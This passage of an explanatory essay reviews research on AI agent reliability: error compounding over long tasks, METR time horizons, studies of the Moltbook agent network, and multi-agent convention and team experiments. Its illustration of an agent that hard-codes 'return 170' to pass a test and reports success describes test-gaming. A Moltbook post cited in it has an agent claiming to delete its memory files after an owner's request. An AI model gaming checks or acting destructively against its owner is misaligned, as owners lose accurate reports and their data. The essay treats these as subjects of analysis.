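All but the two smallest models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which shouldn't happen if each step carries the same risk of error.

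Models might get worse because the context grows longer or because it contains their earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote a model's history of up to 100 turns, choosing what share of its previous answers were wrong. Even with a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length does some harm. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did on the next turn. Larger models coped better with length, and the largest were almost perfect after a long correct history, but they remained just as vulnerable to a history full of errors.

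The token-level account explains this well. Much of a model's training consists of continuing text in keeping with what came before, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Sinha and colleagues proposed this explanation and tested it by varying the number of errors. Someone unfamiliar with next-token prediction might have expected the opposite, since people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

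The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that rewards for correct answers may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever it is reading, or that the harness may help by removing the reasoning from previous turns, so that the model approaches each sum afresh. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers helped only partly, while deleting the earlier history reduced the problem.

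*LEAD* (2026) describes a stricter version of this last remedy for puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. Each call to the model receives only the current position and returns one move and the new position. The model sees no record of earlier moves, so it can't become more error-prone from seeing its past mistakes. But if it returns a wrong position, the next call still receives it.

Deleting the history helped here, but deleting the reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 greatly hurt performance. The tasks differ in where the necessary information is. An agent can continue a running total or a Tower of Hanoi puzzle from its current state alone, so the history can only confuse it. In an unfamiliar game, the agent learns the rules by making moves and seeing what happens, and if it can no longer see what it learned, it has to learn it again. Both harnesses feed tokens to a next-token predictor, so to know which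 will work better, an engineer needs to know what the task requires the agent to remember.

The experiments on running totals used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Those models already differed widely from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120 numbers in a single reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier errors led to later ones in more realistic tests of agents, including one where an agent shops on a website.

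### Do agents have a half-life?

Puzzles and running totals show what can go wrong, but they are unlike most work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, collects tasks such as software projects and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to an agent's results to find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. A one-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not how long the agent works.

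Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's early results looked like radioactive decay. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same risk of failure for every minute of human work in the task. If the 50 per cent horizon is h, the probability of completing a task of length t is then

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

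This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives t = 0.32 × h, so an agent should succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon would reach 80 per cent on 19-minute tasks, 90 per cent on 9-minute tasks and 99 per cent on 52-second tasks.

METR's figures for a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, don't fit a constant risk well. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the model's 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80 per cent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the risk were constant, the 80 per cent horizon would be at least 5 hours 9 minutes. METR warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But for a constant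 risk to fit the 80 per cent horizon, the 50 per cent horizon would have to be about 9 hours 40 minutes, far below METR's estimate.

Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' hazard rates probably decline, meaning that an agent becomes less likely to fail at any given moment as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this can't be inferred from success falling off more slowly than Ord expected as tasks get longer, because tasks of the same length may differ greatly in difficulty.

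For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest, and its risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. On average, it completes 72 per cent of one-hour tasks, 41 per cent of four-hour tasks and 37 per cent of five-hour tasks. Success drops by 28 points over the first hour but by only 4 points between the fourth and the fifth. That later drop is about a tenth of the remaining successes, still a much smaller share than in the first hour. The loss slows because the agent has little chance of completing the harder tasks when they are long, so nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier ones.

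Zhao's solution is to run the same task more than once. If the risk of failure is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task does, which is 56 per cent of the time in the example. If the risk falls during a task, two successes should be as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long. If it rises, the equivalent task should be less than twice as long.

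Zhao applied this to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in the first version of METR's tests, the evidence pointed to a rising risk. In the second version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer, which these data can't confirm. A rising risk could mean that agents become more likely to fail as they work, or only that the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths to distinguish between these explanations.

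Zhao also mentions a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when METR ran the same agent on the same task repeatedly, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this would happen in about 60 per cent of cases if the runs were independent. Success therefore seems to depend largely on a lasting match or mismatch between the agent and the task, because if failures came mostly from unlucky tokens, an agent that failed at a task would often succeed on the next attempt. This is consistent with the zero-temperature experiment, where removing the random draws didn't prevent failure.

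### Which failures follow from predicting tokens

The token-level account works well when a model has to write a long answer in one go, without tools, and a single slip counts as failure. It explains why accuracy falls with length, why small improvements make much longer answers possible, and why a model without reasoning training is more likely to make mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in its context. These are specific expectations that an experiment could have contradicted, as is the expectation that a model decodes probable messages better than improbable ones, which McCoy and colleagues confirmed.

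An agent's error rate per token is only a small part of what we need to know. Suppose a model makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 tokens and has to write 100,000. LeCun's formula gives it almost no chance of success. But the shop agent might finish easily if it runs the tests after every change, while an agent that moves money might fail at its first mistake. To predict the outcome, we have to know where in the loop something checks the work, how many mistakes the check misses and whether the agent can undo them. When several agents pass results to one another, we also need to know whether each agent catches the mistakes in what it receives.

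Tests, interpreters and voting rules are ordinary software, as a reductionist can point out, and nothing mysterious happens when a model uses them. But a reductionist who makes this point concedes that one system can be nearly certain to fail and another with the same predictor nearly certain to succeed, because their parts are connected differently.

Feedback can also mislead. The shop's test checks only that 15 per cent off 200 gives 170. An agent that replaced the function with `return 170` would pass the test, end the loop and report success, and the shop would charge every customer 170. Each token in that repair could have been probable, and running the agent again might well produce the same result. The shop would need a second test with a different price to catch the error.

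## Moltbook: how much came from the agents and how much from their owners

The shop agent worked alone and got its feedback from a test. On Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, agents got feedback from one another through comments and votes. Many people took what the agents did there as a sign that they develop behaviour of their own when they interact, while critics replied that the owners had told them to act that way. The site is a good place to check the claim that an agent's behaviour comes from its prompts, because researchers could read some of those prompts and sometimes find out who wrote them.

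### How an agent came to post

Moltbook looks like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and themed communities. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, says he had his AI assistant write all the code, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. People were meant only to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness.

According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an owner starts the process of joining Moltbook by telling an agent to read a file that explains how to register. The agent then receives an access key and a link that the owner uses to claim the account.

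After that, the owner doesn't have to type anything. OpenClaw's timer, called a heartbeat, wakes the agent every half hour to four hours. The harness then assembles a context that includes SOUL.md, a file that sets the agent's tone, interests and limits. The SOUL.md examined in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included lines such as "Have opinions" and "You're becoming someone". The agent also fetches Moltbook's current instructions, which included "upvote generously", then reads posts and decides whether to write. Another file from the site suggested topics, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life".

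Within days, the site had posts about the agents' own consciousness, manifestos declaring humans obsolete, talk of a secret language, and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* lists the religion's five tenets: memory is sacred, the shell can change, serve without subservience, the heartbeat is prayer, and context is consciousness. One owner said his agent had invented the religion while he slept. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called the site "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

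Three of the five tenets refer to parts of the harness. A verse of the scripture says, in translation, that the writer wakes every session without memory and is only what it has written itself to be. The SOUL.md that Dube and colleagues examined says "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory". Their copy of OpenClaw dates from a few days after the church appeared, so the similarity doesn't prove that an agent paraphrased its instructions. But much of the material was already in the prompt, whoever composed the verse.

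### 88 agents per owner

The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database showed that they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. The researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single agent. The same flaw let people post under any agent's name, and The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that one dramatic post came from a person who did so.

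The ratio discredits the population figure, but it doesn't show that people wrote the posts. If anything, an owner with 88 agents is less likely to dictate what each one says.

Sceptics also disagreed about what had produced the posts. CNBC reported that people appeared to direct each one. Simon Willison called the content "complete slop" and thought agents were replaying science fiction from their training data, an explanation close to that of Muldowney and colleagues. The first account attributes the posts to the owners and the second to the models' training, so only the second implies that agents could keep producing similar posts without their owners.

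### Regular as a heartbeat

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to separate the owners' influence from the agents' own activity by looking at timing. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever it suits. Li therefore calculated each agent's coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

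If an agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart, the average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, so the CoV is about 0.18. If they are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours apart, the average is still 4 hours but the CoV is about 1.4. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

The sample covered 14 days and contained 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Only 9,838 agents had posted the five times needed for classification. The method classified 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous. Because it left the other 82 per cent of agents unclassified, it labelled only about one in ten of all agents as human-influenced.

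The labels can also be wrong. An agent that wakes every four hours and, without any prompting, posts on a random half of the times it wakes would have a CoV of about 0.71, which is ambiguous. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. A single interruption can raise the CoV further. Twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 48 hours give a CoV of about 1.5, so the agent would be labelled "human-influenced" unless the calculation left out the gap.

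Posts can also be wrongly counted as autonomous. If an owner orders an agent to advertise something every four hours, the agent will post very regularly. In one group of posts about "CLAW Mint", a way of claiming a cryptocurrency, 64 per cent counted as autonomous. Regular timing suggests that a timer triggered a post, but the owner may still have decided what it would say.

Li's main check on the method uses the shutdown that followed the security breach. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours by Li's count, though two of the times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. It also cancelled every access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, against 36.9 per cent overall, and Li concludes that agents under human influence returned first. But elsewhere Li writes that timer-driven agents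 needed no manual reconnection and resumed before their owners did, and reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 to 47.9 per cent. The figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the two explanations contradict each other. If every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, the order of return mainly shows which owners were paying attention.

The results also changed a great deal in five days. Li's earlier version, which used fewer posts and required at least three per agent, classified 26.5 per cent as autonomous and 36.8 per cent as human-influenced. Irregular agents also published more promotional content and more often belonged to owners with no followers on X. Both patterns supported the method, but neither held in the later version, which used more data.

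### Who started the religion?

Li searched for the first post on each of six topics that had drawn attention, and compared how common the topic was before and after the shutdown:

| Topic | Timing of the first agent to post | Share of posts before and after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% | Human |
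| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Human |
| Anti-human manifestos | Ambiguous | 0.43%, then 0.06% | Human |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 17.2%, then 4.4% | Suggested by the site |
| Secret language | Unclassified | 0.75%, then 0.48% | Mixed |

Li stresses that none of the six trends began with a clearly autonomous agent. But the method could classify only four of the first posters, and only 15.3 per cent of all classifiable agents counted as autonomous. Four classifiable agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), so this result would be unsurprising even if an agent's timing had nothing to do with whether it starts a trend.

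The declines after the shutdown are also weak evidence. Li takes them as a sign that owners had been sustaining the topics. But "my human", a phrase in Moltbook's own instructions, declined more than Crustafarianism did, and Li attributes that decline to a disruption of the site's suggestions. Topics can also decline as their novelty wears off, whether agents or owners are writing the posts.

Tracing particular posts gives better evidence. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. People were clearly responsible for those. The church is harder to judge, because the agent's owner says it acted alone but the irregular posting record suggests otherwise.

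### Coins and short replies

Two larger studies describe what was on the site without trying to classify each author. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments from 175,036 agents over 61 days. Most of the posts, 62.8 per cent, were financial transactions such as this one:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

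The post claims 100 units of a cryptocurrency called CLAW, and a program outside Moltbook reads it and credits the agent. Outside developers had introduced the scheme, and owners set their agents to take part. On 9 February, the busiest day, 96 per cent of 371,221 posts were transactions. That day had far more posts than Li's entire sample, which runs to 10 February and which Li calls complete. Studies of Moltbook have therefore examined quite different collections of posts.

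Ayan also grouped the remaining 815,779 posts by topic. AI tools and the work of agents made up 29 per cent, and consciousness, identity and memory only 7 per cent. To find out whether agents read what they replied to, Ayan used software that converts texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists, giving more closely related texts a higher score. Comments scored 0.182 on average with the posts they answered and 0.117 with randomly chosen posts. So the comments were on topic more than chance would explain, but 93.4 per cent replied directly to a post rather than to another comment.

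Dube and colleagues found the same shallowness in 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from 47,379 agents over 23 days. They also measured similarity at each level of a thread:

| Level of the reply | Similarity to the comment it answers | Similarity to the original post |
|---|---|---|
| First | (It answers the post itself) | 0.230 |
| Second | 0.477 | 0.288 |
| Third | 0.433 | 0.335 |

They describe the threads as drifting, but only one of these measures falls. Similarity to the original post rises, probably because agents keep replying only in threads that stay on topic. Few threads get that deep, since only 0.08 per cent of comments are at the third level or deeper. Li's claim that human influence fades with a "half-life" of 0.58 levels rests mainly on a different measure, reply length, which falls from 119 words to 65 and then 16. But a short reply can still follow the first post's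 instructions exactly.

Dube and colleagues offer the best support for the view that prompts explain the agents' behaviour. In the agent they examined, the harness supplied about 25,300 tokens of system prompt, tool descriptions, personality files and site instructions before the agent saw any posts. A typical 200-token post made up less than 1 per cent of the context. What the agent read on the site was also lost after the session unless the agent saved it. Dube and colleagues found many posts about being an agent and many polite replies that did not advance the conversation, as we should expect under those conditions.

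But a small share of the context can have a large effect. The shop agent's task came from one line among pages of other text, and Ayan's comparison shows that agents did respond to the posts they read. Dube and colleagues also found posts they couldn't trace to any file. In one, an agent compared checking software to the way Islamic scholars verify a saying of the Prophet through its chain of transmission. That knowledge must have come from the model's training.

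The prompts also had several authors. Owners wrote some of the text, OpenClaw's developers and Moltbook's operators wrote other parts, and other agents wrote the posts that the prompts included. Much of Moltbook's content therefore came from prompts, but not necessarily from owners.

### When pretending counts as doing

Scott Alexander, who also wrote about Moltbook, proposed that pretending to do something counts as doing it if the external effect is the same. This criterion avoids the question of whether the agents meant what they did.

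An agent that "pretends" to claim 100 CLAW still receives 100 CLAW, because the program that credits the coins checks only the post.

In other cases, the post alone doesn't show what the agent did. In one that more than 2 million people saw on X, an agent complained that its owner had asked for a shorter summary of a 47-page document, and added that it was now deleting its memory files en masse. The owner can find out whether the agent ran the command or only joked about it by checking whether the files are still there.

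The church partly passes this test. It had a website, a scripture and dozens of "prophets" who could add verses, so people or agents did found it. But a religion usually also changes how its followers live, and none of these studies shows that Crustafarian agents did their owners' work any differently. The manifestos had even less effect, apart from alarming people who read them.

The criterion can't establish whether an agent is conscious, because an agent that felt something and one that only wrote as if it did could publish the same post. It also can't establish who wrote a post, because a person who used the database flaw to post as an agent had the same effect the agent would have had. It helps in deciding how seriously to take what happened, but not in dividing the credit between agents and owners.

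### After the excitement

Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The site is still running, and at the start of October it listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which it had verified only 214,000 as belonging to a person. Exame analysed 24,538 posts and found that the ten most active accounts wrote 52 per cent of those from June to September, up from 6 per cent in the early weeks. The share of posts containing terms related to consciousness fell from 5.4 to 1.1 per cent, and the share mentioning Crustafarianism fell from 16.7 to 0.7 per cent, while posts about agents' engineering problems became more common. Exame's early figure for Crustafarianism is more than thirty times Li's, so these shares depend heavily on the sample and the search terms.

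Later studies of the whole site disagree about how social it was. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and found many of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. But similar patterns can have different causes, as Schelling's boards showed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found "profound inertia rather than adaptation", although it assumed that no people took part. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data, and towards the kinds of post that got upvotes. If that is right, training and interaction both led agents to depart from their instructions.

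### An experiment that could separate the causes

Nobody controlled who joined Moltbook, which model an agent used, what its owner told it or what it had read. The agents also shared one site and could influence one another, so for a question such as whether agents tend to found religions, millions of comments amount to a single trial.

Dube and colleagues suggest shortening or rotating the personality file, and giving agents a lasting memory of what they read. Either change would test one cause. To separate owners' instructions, shared training and interaction, researchers would need many private copies of the forum with no people on them. They could then vary the personality file, the model, and whether agents read one another's posts or only a fixed set of old ones:

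| Main cause of a new religion | What the researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Religions become rare when a plain file replaces the usual one |
| Shared training | Agents with plain files invent similar religions even when they can't read one another, and a different model changes the result |
| Interaction | Religions spread only where agents read one another, and identical groups end up with different ones |

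They would also have to test combinations, because a personality file might lead to a religion only when agents can read one another's posts. Controlled experiments on smaller groups of agents have begun to make such comparisons. With a full record of every context, researchers could also take the post in which an agent founded a church, delete one earlier comment from what the agent had read, and rerun that model call a hundred times to see how often the agent still founds one.

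## Experiments on groups of agents

In experiments on small groups of agents, unlike on Moltbook, researchers write every prompt and record every answer. They want to know whether a group has properties that studying a single agent wouldn't reveal.

### Twenty-four agents agree on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli gave groups of agents a problem with no right answer. In each turn of their "naming game", a program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.

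An agent's prompt contains the rules and a record of its last five turns, including both players' choices and the points. It describes a game between two players, so the agent isn't told that it belongs to a group or that its partner changes. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole group. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every turn, so agents couldn't converge on a letter just because it was listed first.

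The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models, with one model per group. Groups using each model came to agree on a single letter. They did so within about 15 rounds, except for those using Llama 2, the oldest model. With Llama 3, groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

To see how this happens, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M and measured how a single Llama 3.1 agent responds to different memories:

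| What the agent remembers | Chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| It chose M and so did its partner | 99.0% |
| It chose Q and so did its partner | 0.3% |
| It chose Q, its partner chose M | 95.1% |
| It chose M, its partner chose Q | 0.5% |
| Q against M, then M against Q | 54.9% |
| M against Q, then Q against M | 84.8% |

An agent almost always repeats a letter that matched and switches after a mismatch. Suppose agent 1 chooses Q and its partner, agent 2, chooses M, so both lose points, while agents 3 and 4 both choose M and gain points. The program then pairs agent 1 with agent 3 and agent 2 with agent 4. Agent 1 probably switches to M and agent 3 repeats it, so they match. Agent 2 probably switches to Q while agent 4 repeats M, so agent 2 fails again.

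Agent 2 has now failed once with each letter, and it returns to M 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent that had failed with Q first and then with M would return to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. This difference gives M a small advantage. As M becomes more common, agents that choose it match more often, so they keep choosing it.

The final results were far more lopsided than the agents' first choices:

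| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that agreed on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that can appear even when individual agents have none. The evidence is overwhelming for the Llama models but weak for Claude, because 40 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

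### Does one agent's behaviour explain the group's?

The agents were unbiased only in the sense that they had no clear preference before their first turn. Once they had a memory, their responses to Q and M differed, and anyone could have found this out by testing one agent. There are eight common memories after two turns. If they are equally likely, the average chance that a Llama 3.1 agent chooses M next is

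(54.9 + 84.8 + 100 + 0.4 + 93.6 + 15.9 + 99.9 + 1.1) / 8 ≈ 56.3%

This calculation uses only a single agent's responses and the random pairing, yet it already favours M, the letter that won every time. Stopping one turn earlier would have been misleading, because after a single turn the average chance of choosing M is 48.7 per cent, which slightly favours Q.

With two letters and five remembered turns, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible full memories. Researchers can record an agent's response to each one in a table, then use the table to simulate the group without calling a language model again. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses such tables from four models and reports that the simulations closely reproduce the results with live models.

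So individual behaviour and the pairing rule explain the result, at least in the two-letter game. The convention is weakly emergent, like Schelling's blocks of stars and zeros. With ten letters, the full table would need 10 billion entries, so researchers need a shorter description. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes a related game using two rates: how often a listener rejects a word that is already in its memory, and how often it accepts one that isn't. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent studies have predicted group behaviour from single agents' responses, and asks which responses researchers need to measure.

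This result fits the reductive claim fairly well. Each response comes from next-token probabilities, the memory is context, and the pairing rule is a form of routing. Flint Ashery and colleagues even found a bias in a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, and they read its probabilities directly from its output. But "it predicts tokens" would have fit just as well if the group had settled on Q. Predicting M requires knowing how the agent responds to particular memories and how those memories spread through the group. A safety test that gives each agent an empty memory would find no bias, even though the group develops one.

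### Agreement without interaction

Later studies show that agreement among agents is not always evidence of a group process. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran a naming game on a wider range of models. Six reached a convention as early as the test could detect one. In the five with full records, agents matched on the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 turns, far more often than chance would produce. These agents did not need to influence one another because they shared a habit from the start. Shuffling the list, as Flint Ashery and colleagues did, prevents this particular habit from being mistaken for a group process.

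*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes two-word games run 1,000 times with groups of 24 agents, using four models. Groups could favour a word that individuals did not. This effect was mild in GPT groups, while Llama groups nearly always reached the same result for a given pair of words. A consensus may also reflect random sampling rather than reasoning or bias, according to *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), which finds that larger groups suppress this random drift.

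Real systems may combine several models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tested seven model families and found that the stronger model's preferred name took over in mixed groups. The paper leaves open whether testing the models outside the group could show in advance which name would take over. If it could, this would be another group result that researchers can predict from individual agents.

### How many dissenters overturn a convention?

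Flint Ashery and colleagues also started groups that already agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other, whatever happened. They counted how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest:

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
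| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that began with Q switched to M without any committed agents. In Llama 2 groups, 16 out of 24 agents is a majority. Llama 3's figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because its groups were larger and its agents remembered only three turns.

An earlier experiment with people found that a minority of about 25 per cent could overturn a convention, but these results don't support a similar rule for AI agents. In the later benchmarking study, the convention tipped at 20 per cent with two models and at 30 per cent or more with five. With two others, no minority that the researchers tried overturned it. Groups of agents therefore settle on a convention with many different models, but the tipping point depends on the model. Anyone who wants to know how easily a few hostile agents could take over a group has to test the model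 in question.

### Coordination or resemblance?

Agents may agree because they are coordinating or because they are alike. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which being alike is a disadvantage. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

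If all ten agents always guess the same number as each other, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 203. They may also all lower their guesses after "too high" and raise them after "too low", overshooting each time. To reach the target, some agents have to behave differently from the others.

Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information that several agents provide together but not separately. One of his measures is

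S = I(V_now; V_next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,now; V_next)

V is the group's error (the total minus the target) and Xₖ is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another.

A simplified case with two agents shows how the measure works. Suppose each agent guesses high or low at random, and the group's state depends only on whether the guesses match and carries over to the next round. We can then predict the next state from the present one, which is worth 1 bit, but neither guess alone helps us predict it. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The score is lower if the agents act alike. Suppose they always make the same guess, and that guess is the state that carries over. Either guess alone then provides the full bit, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

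Riedl compared the real records with scrambled ones. He shuffled which agent had made which guess to test whether stable roles mattered. He also shifted the agents' guesses in time, which preserves each agent's own pattern but destroys its alignment with the others.

In the main experiment, he ran 200 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt gave only the rules.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, an occupation, a personality and values.
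- The third prompt combined personas with an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl found signs of synergy under all three prompts, but the evidence comes from small shifts across many groups. With one of his tests, the combined result was highly significant, although only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed individually at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. Information is difficult to estimate from short records, as he acknowledges, so these measures are not very informative about any particular group.

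The prompts made a clearer difference to how the agents coordinated. Personas gave the agents more stable differences from one another, and the instruction to think about others increased these further. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. But the best pair predicted it about as well as all three, so Riedl attributes the stability to alignment between pairs rather than to anything that requires three agents at once.

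The success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents share) predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl does not claim that a team beats a single agent at this game. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents his work as a model for testing whether a group is more than the sum of its parts.

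Changing the prompt does change the behaviour, as the critics say, but the third prompt contains no instruction to guess high or low or to take a particular role. The agents' roles develop over repeated rounds of feedback that depends on everybody's guesses, so explaining those roles requires a record of the whole group.

### When a team beats one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups of agents are useful by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every setup the same tools and total computation budget so that a team couldn't win merely by doing more work.

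In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator, and its agents can also message each other directly.

This table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst teams:

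| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

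In the sixth set, which involved typing commands to a computer, independent teams gained 2 per cent and centralised ones lost 19 per cent. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

The results for finance and Minecraft differ mostly because financial analysis is easier to divide among agents. To analyse a company, one agent can read the news while another studies official filings and a third examines its operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were already easy to see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

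Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to hurt when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in the two task sets added later. It is only a rule of thumb, because office tasks are an exception and the statistical evidence weakened when the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same task set. Their full formula correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of cases not used to fit it, but it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in success.

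Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised ones 7.8, hybrid ones 5.1 and centralised ones 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time, about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, which failed 53.4 per cent of the time. The researchers found that error amplification did not by itself predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams.

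Checking reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents in independent teams ignored information they had already established at a rate of 24.1 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent under a coordinator. Independent agents don't pass mistakes to one another, but no agent removes them from the combined answer either. Agents in hybrid teams had more opportunities to check, but they misread messages or got in one another's way at a rate of 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised teams.

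*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives a similar pattern of gains and losses mathematically, but it cites Kim and colleagues' results as support, so it isn't an independent replication. Kim and colleagues' experiment used models from 2025, and two of its six task sets had only 20 tasks per test. Still, it shows that arranging agents that run the same model differently can nearly double their success or cut it by more than two-thirds, an effect that an explanation mentioning only the model leaves out.

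### Was the July 2026 swarm a civilization?

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and together achieved things that no single agent likely could, according to outside investigators whose findings the writer Venkatesh Rao summarises. Commentators have since argued about what this means.

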